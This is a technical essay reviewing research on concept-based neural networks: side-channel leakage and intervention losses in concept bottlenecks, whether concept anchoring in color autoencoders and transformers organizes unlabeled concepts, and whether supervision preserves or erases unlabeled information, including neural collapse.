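The main test used the 22 bird concepts and a side channel of 500 units. Without the extra loss, correcting the model's concepts did not improve its accuracy. With the loss at a weight of 5, accuracy rose as concepts were corrected, and the model did better than the strict model both before and after the corrections.

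| Measure | Strict model | Side channel with the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy, no corrections | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Mean concept ROC-AUC | 93.9% | 93.7% |

After several corrections, the model with the side channel was also more accurate than the strict model with all 22 concepts corrected. The concepts alone can't explain this, so the side channel must have contributed useful information even after people intervened.

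Espinosa Zarlenga then asked whether the two models use concepts in the same way. Both have linear predictors, so each species has one weight per unit. For each species, the overlap is the number of units whose weights are among the five largest in both models. The average overlap was 4.31 out of 5. It was 4.45 between two strict models with different random seeds, and only 2.01 between the strict model and a side-channel model trained without the extra loss.

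In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga removed the concept loss, picked 22 neurons in the second-to-last layer of an ordinary network, and trained the network with only the task loss and the extra loss. The network became responsive to corrections, and its neurons predicted their assigned concepts with a mean ROC-AUC of 80.8%, where guessing would give 50%.

This supports the simplicity argument, but the network did receive supervision. Training put the true concept labels into the chosen neurons whenever it computed the extra loss, so the predictor could learn what a 1 in each neuron meant. The ordinary task loss would then reward the encoder for producing the same values itself. The experiment shows that concept labels can align a neuron without a loss that directly compares its value with the label.

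The extra loss also made side-channel models responsive on four other data sets, including one with automatically generated labels. One of the four, with 717 scene types, had only about 20 images per class, so some of the models also trained with 75% of the side channel's units switched off at random to keep it from memorizing the images. The loss helps less when interventions overwrite the extra information. With nine animal concepts, the loss raised the accuracy of jointly trained bottlenecks without a side channel above that of the strict model, but their accuracy fell when people began to correct concepts.

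### Concept embedding models

Earlier designs had already kept extra information out of the way of interventions. The concept embedding model (CEM), which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced, computes two vectors for each concept from the image. One, $\hat c_i^+$, represents the concept as present, and the other, $\hat c_i^-$, represents it as absent. The network estimates the probability $\hat p_i$ that the concept is present and passes on the mixture

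$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i\, \hat c_i^+ + (1 - \hat p_i)\, \hat c_i^-.$$

Suppose the network gives black wings a probability of 0.1, and an ornithologist corrects this to 1. The mixture of 10% "present" vector and 90% "absent" vector becomes the "present" vector alone. That vector was computed from this photograph, so it can still encode the beak.

The 2022 paper also introduced RandInt, which replaces each predicted probability with the true label 25% of the time during training. CEMs trained this way responded strongly to corrections, whereas side-channel models of the same size barely responded. CEMs also tolerated a few wrong corrections, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues count as an advantage. They suggest that the wrong vector still carries information about the task. But this means that the predictor relies partly on something other than the stated concept. Almudévar and colleagues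 criticize CEMs for amplifying leakage.

RandInt and the newer loss train on very different cases, although Espinosa Zarlenga describes RandInt as an implicit version of the newer loss. With 22 concepts, RandInt corrects 5.5 on average, and the chance that it corrects all 22 is about one in 18 trillion. The newer loss always corrects all of them, which may be why it made large side-channel models responsive when RandInt had not. A third method, the intervention-aware CEM (IntCEM) from *Learning to Receive Help* (2023), learns which concepts to ask about and penalizes wrong answers more heavily after longer sequences of corrections.

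### How much the side channel decides

The overlap in top weights is good evidence that the two bird models connect each species with the same concepts, since two random sets of five from 22 concepts would share only about 1.1 on average. But it is weak evidence that the models make predictions in the same way, because it ignores the other 517 weights for each species. If five concept weights have a size of 2 and 500 side-channel weights have a size of 0.1, the five concept weights are the largest but make up only a sixth of the combined size.

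The units also have different scales. A concept unit ranges from 0 to 1, so a weight of 2 can change a species' score by at most 2. The side-channel units are unbounded, so one that ranges from −20 to 20 can change the score by 8 with a weight of only 0.2.

A more direct test is to replace the side channel's values with ones that don't depend on the image and count how often the prediction stays the same. Debot and Marra (2025) do this in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* and call the share of unchanged predictions the Sidechannel Independence Score. Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't report this score, but the accuracies allow a rough estimate. If the bird model's concepts alone could support about 47.6% accuracy, as in the strict model, then the side channel must change the answer for at least a quarter of the photographs to reach 73.3%. The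 model's score would then be at most about 74%, however similar the top weights are.

Debot and Marra also found that networks use side channels they don't need. In one task, the network adds two handwritten digits, and the labeled concepts completely determine the answer. Models trained only for accuracy still relied heavily on the side channel, even those with predictors flexible enough to do without it. With a penalty on this reliance, the flexible models were accurate without the side channel. For a linear model of celebrity photographs, the penalty moved much of the total weight from the side channel to the concepts, while accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%. These results weaken the inference that leaked information must have been necessary.

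A side channel can also make up for a weak predictor. If the answer is "exactly one of two concepts is true", the two concept labels determine it, but no linear function of them can compute it. A side channel can supply "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", which a linear predictor can add to get the answer. Some of what looks like missing information may therefore be combinations of concepts that were already labeled.

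Kalampalikis and colleagues controlled the model's reliance on the side channel with dropout, which switches off side-channel units at random during training. Higher dropout made the concepts more important to the prediction. With a dropout rate of only 10%, concept importance fell below their threshold for an interpretable model once about 40% of the concepts were missing.

### When the images change

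Correcting every concept in a strict bottleneck gives the predictor the same input whether the photograph is clean or noisy. In a CEM or a side-channel model, the extra information still comes from the noisy photograph, and the predictor may never have seen such values. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*. In their experiments, random black and white pixels left CEMs much less accurate than on clean images, even after people had corrected all the concepts. Strict bottlenecks fully recovered their clean-image accuracy, but it was lower than that of CEMs.

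The researchers propose that, after a correction, a model should do at least as well as a classifier that sees only the corrected concepts. On noisy images, none of the existing designs that cope well with missing concepts reliably met this standard.

Their alternative, MixCEM, gives each concept two vectors that are fixed across images and adds an image-specific part to each. It multiplies the image-specific part by $1 - H(\hat p_i)$, where $H$ is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits. This factor is 0.92 at a probability of 0.99, 0.53 at 0.9, and zero at 0.5. Noise usually makes concept predictions less certain, so MixCEM uses less of the extra information when it is least reliable. Training also drops the image-specific parts at random and rewards correct answers from the fixed vectors alone.

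With nine animal concepts and noisy images, MixCEM's accuracy after corrections was up to about 48% better than the CEM's and 41% better than IntCEM's. It met the minimum standard on most data sets, but not on CIFAR-10 and only partly on celebrity faces. On clean images without corrections, it trailed the best concept-based model by at most about two points.

Before any corrections, the gating helped much less. On birds with 22 concepts, corrupting 5% of the pixels reduced the CEM's accuracy from 74.4% to 24.1% and MixCEM's from 74.5% to 29.7%. Most of that drop has little to do with leakage, since noise also makes the concepts harder to recognize. MixCEM's main advantage is that human corrections recover more of the lost accuracy, but experts can't make them if the noise keeps them from recognizing the concepts too. *V-CEM* (2025) describes another variant that responds better than CEMs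 to corrections on unfamiliar inputs.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can be dangerous when the data shift, but the 2026 experiments don't test the new loss on shifted images. The loss keeps the side channel fully active during corrections, so it offers no obvious protection from noise.

The position paper also sets aside *shortcut learning*, in which a network relies on a feature that happens to predict the answer in the training data. Shortcuts are a general problem of neural networks, as the paper says, but the amount of leakage a design allows seems to affect how much damage they do. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained models on bird photographs whose backgrounds were correlated with the species, then tested them without that correlation. With an incomplete concept set and all concepts corrected, MixCEM's accuracy was more than ten points higher than IntCEM's. The researchers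 believe fixed vectors help because they can't carry the background of a particular photograph. A side channel can, and no concept label would reveal this to a user.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

The extra loss trains the predictor on two situations, one with no corrections and one with every concept corrected. People usually correct only some of the concepts. A radiologist might check two out of ten, and nobody will check 112 bird attributes. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026), a reply co-written by Espinosa Zarlenga, examines these partial corrections.

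They first prove that a correction can do harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. In their construction, the side channel stores whether the *predicted* concept and an unlabeled feature differ. Suppose wing color $C$ and beak shape $U$ are each 0 or 1, and the answer is $Y = C + 3U$, so the answer for a bird with $C = 1$ and $U = 1$ is 4.

1. The network wrongly predicts a wing value of 0. The beak value is 1, so the two differ and the side channel stores 1.
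2. The predictor starts from the wing value of 0, sees that the beak differs from it, and correctly concludes that the beak is 1. It answers 3, which is off by 1.
3. Someone corrects the wing to 1. The side channel still indicates a difference, so the predictor now concludes that the beak is 0. It answers 1, which is off by 3.

If the network gets the wing wrong 5% of the time, correcting it raises the average squared error from 0.05 to 0.45. Localization holds exactly in this example, while sufficiency falls short by 0.29 bits out of one. Making concept errors rarer reduces both the shortfall and the harm. The proof keeps the harm large by increasing the beak's effect on the answer, so the claim that harm can be "arbitrarily large" depends on the scale of the answer.

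The example shows that the two conditions aren't enough, which Espinosa Zarlenga already acknowledged in more general terms. It isn't a counterexample to the extra loss, because training with that loss would favor a side channel that stores the beak itself. The predictor could then answer perfectly once given the true wing color.

In their reply, Verghese and colleagues tested the extra loss by training side-channel models on each of 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198 without the extra loss, but lowered it by 0.0019 with the extra loss. Even then, 91.2% of the orders passed through at least one state in which the model did worse than with no corrections.

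That percentage overstates the harm because the researchers counted any rise above 0.00000001. The largest rise along the way averaged 0.0054, which lowers the probability of the correct species by about 0.5% on a typical photograph. But these figures are averages over the test images, so a correction could do much more damage to the prediction for a particular bird. The extra loss also had a weight of only 1, compared with 5 in the earlier bird experiment.

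The harm was greater for concept sets that left more of the species information unexplained. This is a problem for the fourth view, because those are the sets that most need extra information. In simulations with five labeled concepts, giving the unlabeled ones more influence on the answer also made harmful orders more common, but it didn't increase the largest harm along the way.

Verghese and colleagues propose another term, which penalizes the model whenever correcting one more concept increases its task loss:

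$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big].$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the task loss after correcting the concepts in $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. Training draws $S$ and $i$ at random. The penalty can change the side channel and the predictor but not the concept predictions, so the network can't reduce it by predicting concepts differently.

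Adding this term to the earlier loss reduced the average largest rise from 0.0054 to 0.0004 and the share of harmful orders from 91.2% to 51.4%. Species accuracy stayed at about 78% in all three versions. Concept predictions became somewhat less accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.141 without either loss, 0.156 with the earlier loss alone and 0.146 with both. People don't correct concepts in random order, and the researchers leave open how well the method works when users choose the concepts that look most relevant.

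## Whether related concepts cluster because of the labels or because of the data

In the color autoencoder with only red anchored, orange was an estimated 44 degrees from red, yellow was about 65 degrees away, and cyan was at the opposite end of red's axis. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski attribute this arrangement to the anchor, writing that supervising red "organizes related concepts around the anchor point".

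Two other causes could produce the same result. Orange is close to red in the RGB values that the network receives, so a network trained without labels might also put them close together. And because the labels were noisy, some orange inputs were labeled red, so the anchor may have pulled orange directly.

A developer might anchor "deception" in a language model, hoping that flattery and misleading omissions will gather around it. If anchors attract related concepts, a few labels for deception might be enough to capture these too. If an anchor only determines where an existing cluster goes, concepts that the training data keep separate from deception will stay separate, and the developer will miss them.

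### Red labels that fell on other colors

Under the labeling rule, $p_{\text{red}} = 0.08\,[r(1 - g/2 - b/2)]^8$, the chance of getting the red label on each draw is 8% for pure red and about 0.8% for orange. For magenta and yellow, the bracketed term equals 0.5, so the chance falls to 0.03%. With about 188 draws of each grid color per run, yellow would get a red label in roughly one run out of 17.

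These counts understate the pull on orange. The anchor loss for a color at angle $\theta$ from the anchor is $1 - \cos\theta$, and its slope is $\sin\theta$. The slope is zero for a color that has already reached the anchor, so once red is in place, further red labels hardly move it. For a labeled color 44 degrees away, the slope is still 0.69. So while the anchor term stays active, much of its remaining force acts on red's neighbors.

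Stray red labels may well explain part of orange's position, but they can't directly explain yellow's, since yellow never received one in most runs. Green, cyan and blue could not get one. Pulling orange could still have moved yellow through the weights that all colors share, which would be a real case of an anchor organizing an unlabeled concept.

### How much the RGB values predict

We can make an exact prediction of the error from deleting dimension 1 using only the color data, if we assume that the autoencoder simply copies the RGB cube into its latent space, rotated so that red lies along that dimension. With the origin at middle gray, red is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and cyan is its exact opposite. Deleting dimension 1 removes each color's component along red. For orange, (0.5, 0, −0.5), this component has length 0.58, so the mean squared error over the three channels is $0.58^2/3 \approx 0.11$.

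The table compares this prediction with the errors in the single-anchor network after Fraser zeroed dimension 1.

| Color | Chance of a red label | Error predicted from RGB alone | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8% | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Orange | 0.8% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Yellow | 0.03% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Lime | about 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Green | 0% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Teal | 0% | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Cyan | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

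For red and orange, the errors after projecting out red (0.23 and 0.12) are closer still. The prediction uses labels only to decide the direction of red. It correctly predicts the order of the hues, the symmetry about lime, and cyan's place at the far end. Orange and teal have the same measured error, although only orange could receive red labels, so the stray labels seem to have had little effect on this measure.

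Some of this agreement may be luck, because the calculation ignores the fact that the real network puts its colors on a sphere in four dimensions. An anchor could also have reinforced an arrangement that the data already favored. But if the inputs predict the arrangement this well, the arrangement is very weak evidence that the anchor produced it.

To explain why the error should grow with similarity to red, Fraser and Wielopolski assume that colors similar to red in the input will also align with red in the latent space. They call this "an empirical relationship induced by training" and attribute it to the anchoring of red. The only network they report without a red anchor is the one that confined vibrant colors to two dimensions. They don't compare how close other colors were to red in that network and in the anchored ones, so their results can't separate the anchor's effect from that of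 ordinary reconstruction.

### Color networks without an anchor

Two of the project's early notebooks also contain networks without a red anchor. The clearest case is *Experiment 1.2*, an autoencoder with two latent dimensions and no labels or anchor. It was trained on 538 bright, saturated colors, excluding the hues between teal and blue. After 500 passes through the data, the colors lay around a circle in the order of the color wheel, with a gap where the missing hues belonged. The wheel's orientation changed from run to run, but the relative arrangement and the gap stayed the same.

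The circle again came from the design, because the network scaled every latent vector to length 1. The order of the hues did not need labels either. Saturated hues form a loop in the RGB cube, and a neural network is a continuous function. If it maps different hues to different points on a circle, as reconstruction requires, it can't shuffle their order. A network with more latent dimensions has more freedom, so this argument doesn't fully apply to the four-dimensional autoencoders.

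*Experiment 1.8* comes closer to a proper control. It trained four-dimensional autoencoders with all 31 combinations of five regularizers, always from the same random seed. Fifteen combinations left out the red anchor, and each has a partner that differs only in including it. The only written finding about the anchor is that red isn't at (1, 0, 0, 0) without it, which doesn't show whether orange was still next to red. The notebook saved the latent positions every 200 steps and plotted them, but did not calculate distances between colors.

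Its labels were also much denser than those in the later experiments. Pure red got the label half the time and orange about 2.8% of the time, so a distance comparison based on these runs would overstate the effect sparse labels can have. One seed is also too few for such a comparison.

*Experiment 2.5* tested the reverse situation. It anchored red and removed the constraint that had kept vibrant colors in a plane. Red sat at its anchor and similar colors were still close together, but the vibrant hues no longer formed a color wheel. The notebook describes them as "positioned arbitrarily". The anchor fixed one direction and left the others undetermined, much as the rotation argument predicts for labels on a single axis.

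The results in these notebooks fit a simple account in which the data determine which colors are neighbors and the anchor rotates the whole arrangement so that red points in the chosen direction. Nobody has yet measured whether the anchor also changes the distances between colors.

### Anchoring red in a transformer

When an autoencoder receives RGB values, its input already contains the similarity between colors. Fraser's 2026 experiments removed that similarity from the input by training a small transformer to predict the answers to equations such as "red + blue = purple", with each color represented by a single arbitrary token. The 216 colors combined six levels each of red, green and blue, but the tokens did not encode these levels, so the token for orange was initially no more similar to the token for red than to the token for cyan.

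Even so, the transformer learned the color cube without any anchor. Fraser fitted a linear probe to the embeddings of all colors but one, used it to predict the RGB values of the missing color, and repeated this for each color. The predictions were close to the true values. The network could have inferred the colors' positions only from the equations, in which two similar colors give similar results when mixed with the same partner. An explanation based on the data therefore has to include the task as well as the inputs.

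A further experiment, without an anchor, gives less support to the idea that related concepts cluster by themselves. Fraser trained a network on color names and hexadecimal codes, such as "red" and #f00, which mean exactly the same thing, but never used both in one equation. The network learned both tasks well but represented the two vocabularies differently. Fraser also trained another version on mixed equations. It could mix a named color with a coded one, but its two sets of representations remained separate.

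Fraser then anchored red in six preregistered experiments (2.1.6 to 2.1.11). The anchor acted on the *residual stream*, the vector that a transformer keeps for each token and updates at every layer. Here the vector had 64 dimensions and a length of 1. Without an anchor, all the colors were nearly perpendicular to the chosen axis, as expected for unrelated directions in such a large space. This baseline allows a direct comparison that the published autoencoder results lack, at least for the position of each color relative to the anchor.

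Each label applied to a whole equation, because a realistic label for a language model would cover a passage rather than a particular word. About 0.12% of the training equations had a label. Pure red accounted for 31% of the labeled equations and the ten reddest colors for 85%, so most labels again fell on neighboring colors.

The first run, 2.1.6, deliberately left out the repulsive terms. Red moved to its anchor, but the entire color space also drifted toward that anchor. The labels clearly moved unlabeled concepts, but this hardly shows that they organized them. If every color shifts by the same amount in the same direction, all of them become more similar to the anchor while the differences between them stay the same. Cyan can therefore become more aligned with the anchor without becoming more closely related to red.

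The labels probably explain much of the drift. "Red + blue = purple" has five tokens, and the anchor pulled them all equally toward red, including "blue", the plus sign and the equals sign. The two signs occur in every equation. When the first color was red, the states at all the other positions also ended up pointing toward the anchor.

Experiment 2.1.7 tested two remedies, separately and together. One restored the term that pushes all activations off the reserved axis. The other limited the anchor's pull to the first color in the equation. Both reduced the drift, the second more than the first, and combining them reduced it somewhat further. The second remedy's success supports the idea that the drift came largely from pulling on tokens that weren't red. But that remedy requires knowing which token contains the concept, which people who label passages of ordinary text usually don't know.

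Experiment 2.1.8 therefore adjusted the repulsion. Keeping it strong for longer contained the drift while red stayed well separated from the other colors. In 2.1.9, Fraser let the loss choose its own position, using a soft minimum called mellowmax:

$$m = -\frac{1}{\omega}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\omega d_i}\right).$$

Here $d_i$ is the anchor loss at position $i$, $n$ is the number of positions, and $\omega$ controls how strongly the pull concentrates on the position already closest. If the loss is 0.2 at the red token and 1.0 at each of the other four, plain averaging puts 20% of the pull on the red token. Its share rises to 55% with $\omega = 2$ and to 93% with $\omega = 5$.

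At the embedding layer, the pull settled on the first color although nothing directed it there, and other colors' alignment tracked their redness more closely. Only the softest setting kept this gradation in every run. A hard minimum might fix the pull too early on whichever token starts closest, though Fraser did not test that explanation.

In experiment 2.1.10, either color in the equation could trigger the label, and the pull picked out the red one in each equation. It separated red from the other colors just as well as a version that was given the position in advance. The last experiment, 2.1.11, tested whether the recipe could be simplified. A constant anchor weight and half as much training were enough, but the repulsion had to vary over time, because a constant repulsion with the same total strength lost the gradation.

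With repulsion and pooling, reddish colors were partly aligned with the anchor, and other colors were about as unaligned as in networks without an anchor. All anchored versions in the main comparison had exact-match accuracy within 0.02 of the unanchored baseline. Linear probes also recovered the color cube about equally well with and without the anchor, although this comparison was noisy.

That is the best evidence so far that the anchor moved a structure that the task had already produced. But the evidence is incomplete, because a linear probe can compensate for stretching or squeezing along any direction, so the anchor could have pulled orange much closer to red without affecting the probe's accuracy.

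Fraser expects that projecting out or ablating the red direction will reduce accuracy to near chance on equations that involve red, without affecting accuracy on the others. Both interventions are still untested in these transformers.

### Factors that none of the labels name

Unlike anchoring experiments with one labeled concept, studies of multi-task learning can show how the effect of labels grows as their number increases, because researchers choose how many labels a network is trained to predict for each input. Under fairly specific conditions, these studies give stronger evidence than the color experiments that labels organize a representation.

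In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023), Johnston and Fusi trained networks on inputs that mixed five latent variables nonlinearly. Each task was to decide which side of a random boundary the latents fell on, so the tasks depended on combinations of latents and none had to correspond to a single latent. Once there were roughly as many tasks as latents, the individual latents became linearly readable, and a classifier trained on one half of the latent space also worked on the other half.

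Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel gave a theoretical explanation in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, from 2025. In their setting, a network receives noisy evidence and has to estimate how likely each answer is. The idea is easiest to see when the network's best estimate of the latents, $\hat z$, has Gaussian error of size $\sigma$ in every direction. If task $i$ asks whether $w_i \cdot z > b_i$, where $w_i$ has length 1, the correct probability of a "yes" is

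$$p_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_i \cdot \hat z - b_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A network that gets this probability right has implicitly worked out how far $\hat z$ is from the boundary. With $D$ latents, the distances from $D$ boundaries that face in independent directions determine $\hat z$ completely.

Suppose the latents are the three color channels and the tasks ask whether $r+g$, $r+b$ and $g+b$ exceed 1. None of these labels is about red alone. But the distances from the boundaries reveal the three sums, and then

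$$r = \frac{(r+g) + (r+b) - (g+b)}{2}.$$

The noise makes the probabilities graded. Without it, a perfect network could output 0 or 1 every time, and its outputs would no longer reveal any distances.

The number of tasks limits how much this mechanism can help with partial supervision. Three labels that depend only on $r$ and $g$ give no information about $b$, however many images they cover. In the face autoencoder, labels for smile and glasses provide at most two directions, and neither depends on head pose or lighting. A label for red is also only one task, so it can't make the whole three-dimensional color cube readable in this way. Reizinger and colleagues' classification theorem similarly implies that ten latents need at least 11 classes.

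In the color networks, the main task meets the requirement without any concept labels. Reconstruction depends on all three channels, and in the transformer, the correct output depends on the first color in a different way for each of the 216 possible partners. So it's not surprising that the cube appeared in networks without an anchor.

For the second view, the multi-task results suggest choosing labels that depend on overlapping features. For example, "looks over 50" depends on hair, skin and perhaps glasses, and a few dozen such labels might make several unlabeled features readable. But a feature can be readable without having its own axis or lying close to related features, so even this would not produce the neat clusters that anchoring is supposed to provide.

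### A test that would separate the causes

A direct test would train color autoencoders from the same seeds with and without the anchor, then compare the latent distances between all 130,816 pairs of the 512 grid colors. Rotating the latent space doesn't change these distances, so it wouldn't matter that red points in a random direction in the networks without an anchor.

Two networks with the same seed start with the same weights and see the same batches, but small differences can grow during training. The right baseline for the anchor's effect is therefore how much the distances vary between unanchored networks with different seeds. If adding the anchor changes the distances no more than changing the seed does, the data explain the clustering. If the anchor consistently moves orange and yellow closer to red, the labels contributed to the clustering.

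A second version of the anchored network would show whether stray labels were responsible. It would give the red label only to pure red, about 46% of the times that color is drawn, which keeps the total at about 86 labels per run. If orange moves closer to red under the original rule but not under this one, the labels on orange and similar shades caused the shift. If it moves closer under both, the anchor attracts nearby colors even when they have no labels.

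As another check, one could find the direction where red landed in a network without an anchor, project it out, and compute the published selectivity score. The 60 single-anchor runs had an average selectivity of 0.92. A similar score without the anchor would mean that the anchor removes the need to search for red but doesn't make the intervention more selective.

Anchoring an arbitrary set, such as 15 colors picked at random from the cube, would also help. These colors share only the label, so nothing in the data would cluster them. If they still gathered at the anchor and their unlabeled neighbors moved with them, anchors could create clusters as well as move them. The reconstruction objective would probably limit this, because the decoder still has to distinguish the 15 colors, and any rise in its error would measure how much the clustering harms reconstruction. Park shuffled the labels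 of concept bottlenecks for a similar reason, to find out how much the models relied on leakage.

Running 60 seeds in each of the four conditions would take only around 80 minutes, because the network in *Experiment 2.5* trained in about 20 seconds without a graphics processor.

The transformer with two vocabularies is perhaps the most informative case, because it represents "red" and #f00 separately without anchoring. Someone could anchor red using only equations that contain color names, apply the pull only to the "red" token, and check whether #f00 moves closer to the anchor than the codes for other colors do. Neither the data nor stray labels would explain such a move.

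## Whether supervision preserves or erases unlabeled information

Anchoring red left the other colors readable in Fraser's transformer, but that network needed them for its equations. A network that learns only to detect glasses doesn't need hair color, so training could preserve, weaken or remove that information.

### Training on one feature out of three

Hermann and Lampinen tested this in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020). They generated images of single objects whose shape, texture and color varied independently, and trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to recognize just one of these features. They then trained linear probes for all three features. Each feature had seven possible values, so guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. They also ran the same probes on networks with random weights to see what training had added or removed.

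Random weights scramble an image but evidently discard little of it. Probes decoded color perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. In a second data set, each image showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Probes on the same untrained layer identified both letters with over 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

Hermann and Lampinen found that training made the labeled feature easier for probes to read than in the untrained network, unless probe accuracy was already at the maximum. Training made the other features harder to read, though probes still did better than chance. They call these effects enhancement and suppression. They had narrowed two of AlexNet's later layers to 29 units for this task, which may have removed some information, but they also found suppression in ResNet-50, which they did not narrow in this way.

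Training could make a feature less readable even when that feature predicted the label. In another experiment, shape and color each predicted the label perfectly. Color remained almost perfectly readable, while shape became less readable in two of AlexNet's layers than it was before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, the network favored shape. In both cases, the network favored the feature that probes could read more easily before training.

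Hermann and Lampinen varied how often an unlabeled feature matched the labeled one and found about the same amount of suppression at most match rates. The unlabeled feature became slightly easier to read from the representation only when the two matched 90% of the time. A label for glasses may therefore do little to preserve information about age, even if older people wear glasses more often.

An easy feature can also displace a more reliable one. In a simpler experiment with strings of 32 bits, the network could predict the label from a difficult feature that was right 90% of the time or an easy one whose reliability varied. The difficult feature was an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network relied more on the easy feature even when it was right only 80% of the time. In that case, even nonlinear probes recovered the difficult feature poorly.

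However, probes could still read individual input bits with about 80% accuracy, so the network hadn't removed them. Combining the readings of both bits would give the correct exclusive-or $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time if their errors were independent. A probe may therefore fail partly because the network never computed the concept, rather than because training erased it.

These experiments are a good test of how a training task affects other information, but they test partial supervision less directly because they compare trained networks with untrained ones rather than networks trained with and without a concept loss.

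### Information that is present but hard to notice

A concept can be fully available to a network and still account for very little of its activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two independent features separately. The easy feature was the value of one input bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. Both outputs were perfectly accurate on new inputs.

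A follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), *Representation biases*, nevertheless found that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. Variance grows with the square of distance, so the two values of the easy feature were about three times as far apart as those of the hard one. The weaker signal still controlled its output. Shifting activations along the hard feature's direction could reverse the network's answer about that feature without affecting its answer about the easy one, and this took a smaller shift than the easy feature required.

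Learning order explains part of the gap. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. The rest seems to come from the many ways to compute a complicated feature. For example, a network can compute an exclusive-or as "at least one but not both" or by detecting the two valid combinations separately. These methods produce different activation patterns, which may spread the feature over more dimensions. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four input bits.

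Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them. But the bias toward easy features isn't universal. ResNets trained on single objects represented shape more strongly than color, even though they learned color first.

For partial supervision, this suggests that a concept labeled from the start of training could take up much of the variance, leaving unlabeled concepts with weaker signals. Anyone who looked only at the largest patterns of variation would then miss them. In one of the 2024 networks, keeping only the top two principal components preserved the easy feature perfectly but reduced accuracy on the hard one to chance. Recovering the hard feature took at least four components. Lampinen and colleagues expect a similar bias in sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts in language models, because they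 minimize squared reconstruction error and so favor high-variance features.

### Why separating classes can shrink the differences within them

The experiments so far concern features that vary independently of the label. Supervision could also preserve or erase distinctions *within* a labeled class, such as the difference between fluffy and smooth-haired dogs when the only label is "dog".

*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) splits the loss in a way that makes the problem clear. Suppose airplanes and dogs share one label, and the network gives a photograph of an airplane a 60% probability of being an airplane and 30% of being a dog. The loss for predicting the exact class is

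$$-\ln 0.6 \;=\; \underbrace{-\ln 0.9}_{\text{merged class}} \;\underbrace{-\,\ln(0.6/0.9)}_{\text{within the class}} \;\approx\; 0.11 + 0.41.$$

A network trained on the merged label minimizes only the first term, which depends on the 90% total and not on how the network divides it between airplanes and dogs.

This explains why the loss doesn't reward the distinction, but not why training would remove it. We can explain the removal if we assume that training can freely set the last-layer vector $h_i$ of each training image. Let $\mu$ be the average of these vectors over the $n$ images in a class.

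1. With the final classifier fixed, cross-entropy is a convex function of $h_i$. Moving every image in the class to $\mu$ therefore can't increase the average loss. For two classes, suppose that two images have scores of 3 and 1 in favor of the correct class. Their average loss is 0.18, but if both had a score of 2, it would be 0.13.
2. Some differences between images have no effect on the classifier's scores, so removing them leaves the loss unchanged. But they do make the vectors longer, since
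$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert h_i\rVert^2 = \lVert\mu\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert h_i-\mu\rVert^2.$$
3. Any penalty on the length of the vectors therefore favors removing the second term entirely, which puts every image of the class at the same point.

Papyan, Han and Donoho named the resulting pattern *neural collapse* in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They observed it in networks trained past the point where they stopped making errors on the training images. Variation within each class became negligible, and the class averages became equally far apart. Full collapse would also erase the similarities between labeled classes, since cats would be as far from dogs as from trucks.

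Real networks can't move each image's representation freely, because the same weights process every image. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training does not enforce full collapse in practice. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found, using a ResNet-18 trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, that collapse on the training images doesn't guarantee collapse on new ones. In several of its experiments, more collapse on the training images coincided with worse performance on new images or new tasks.

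### Recovering the original classes from merged labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, looked for traces of unlabeled classes after collapse. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. By the usual measures, the representations collapsed into five clusters.

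Within each cluster, the researchers reduced the vectors to two dimensions, split them into two groups with a standard clustering method, and used these groups as new labels for a linear probe. They matched the groups to the original classes in whichever way gave the best score. The probe identified the ten original classes in new photographs with over 93% accuracy, close to that of a network trained on all ten labels. Knowing only the merged class would allow at most 50% accuracy.

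Subclasses can be recovered despite collapse because collapse means only that the differences between them are small relative to the distances between classes, and clustering and probes can magnify small differences. The ten original classes had also formed clusters earlier in training, before the merged labels dominated the representation. Yang and colleagues continued training for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and could still see the subclasses.

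The pairs were unusually easy to separate, since airplanes look nothing like dogs. The researchers therefore also trained on CIFAR-100, using its 20 official groups of five similar classes. Bicycles and motorcycles mixed, although both remained apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also mixed. The classes separated much better when the researchers grouped all 100 at random. The effect also depended on the network's design and training settings. It appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older architecture.

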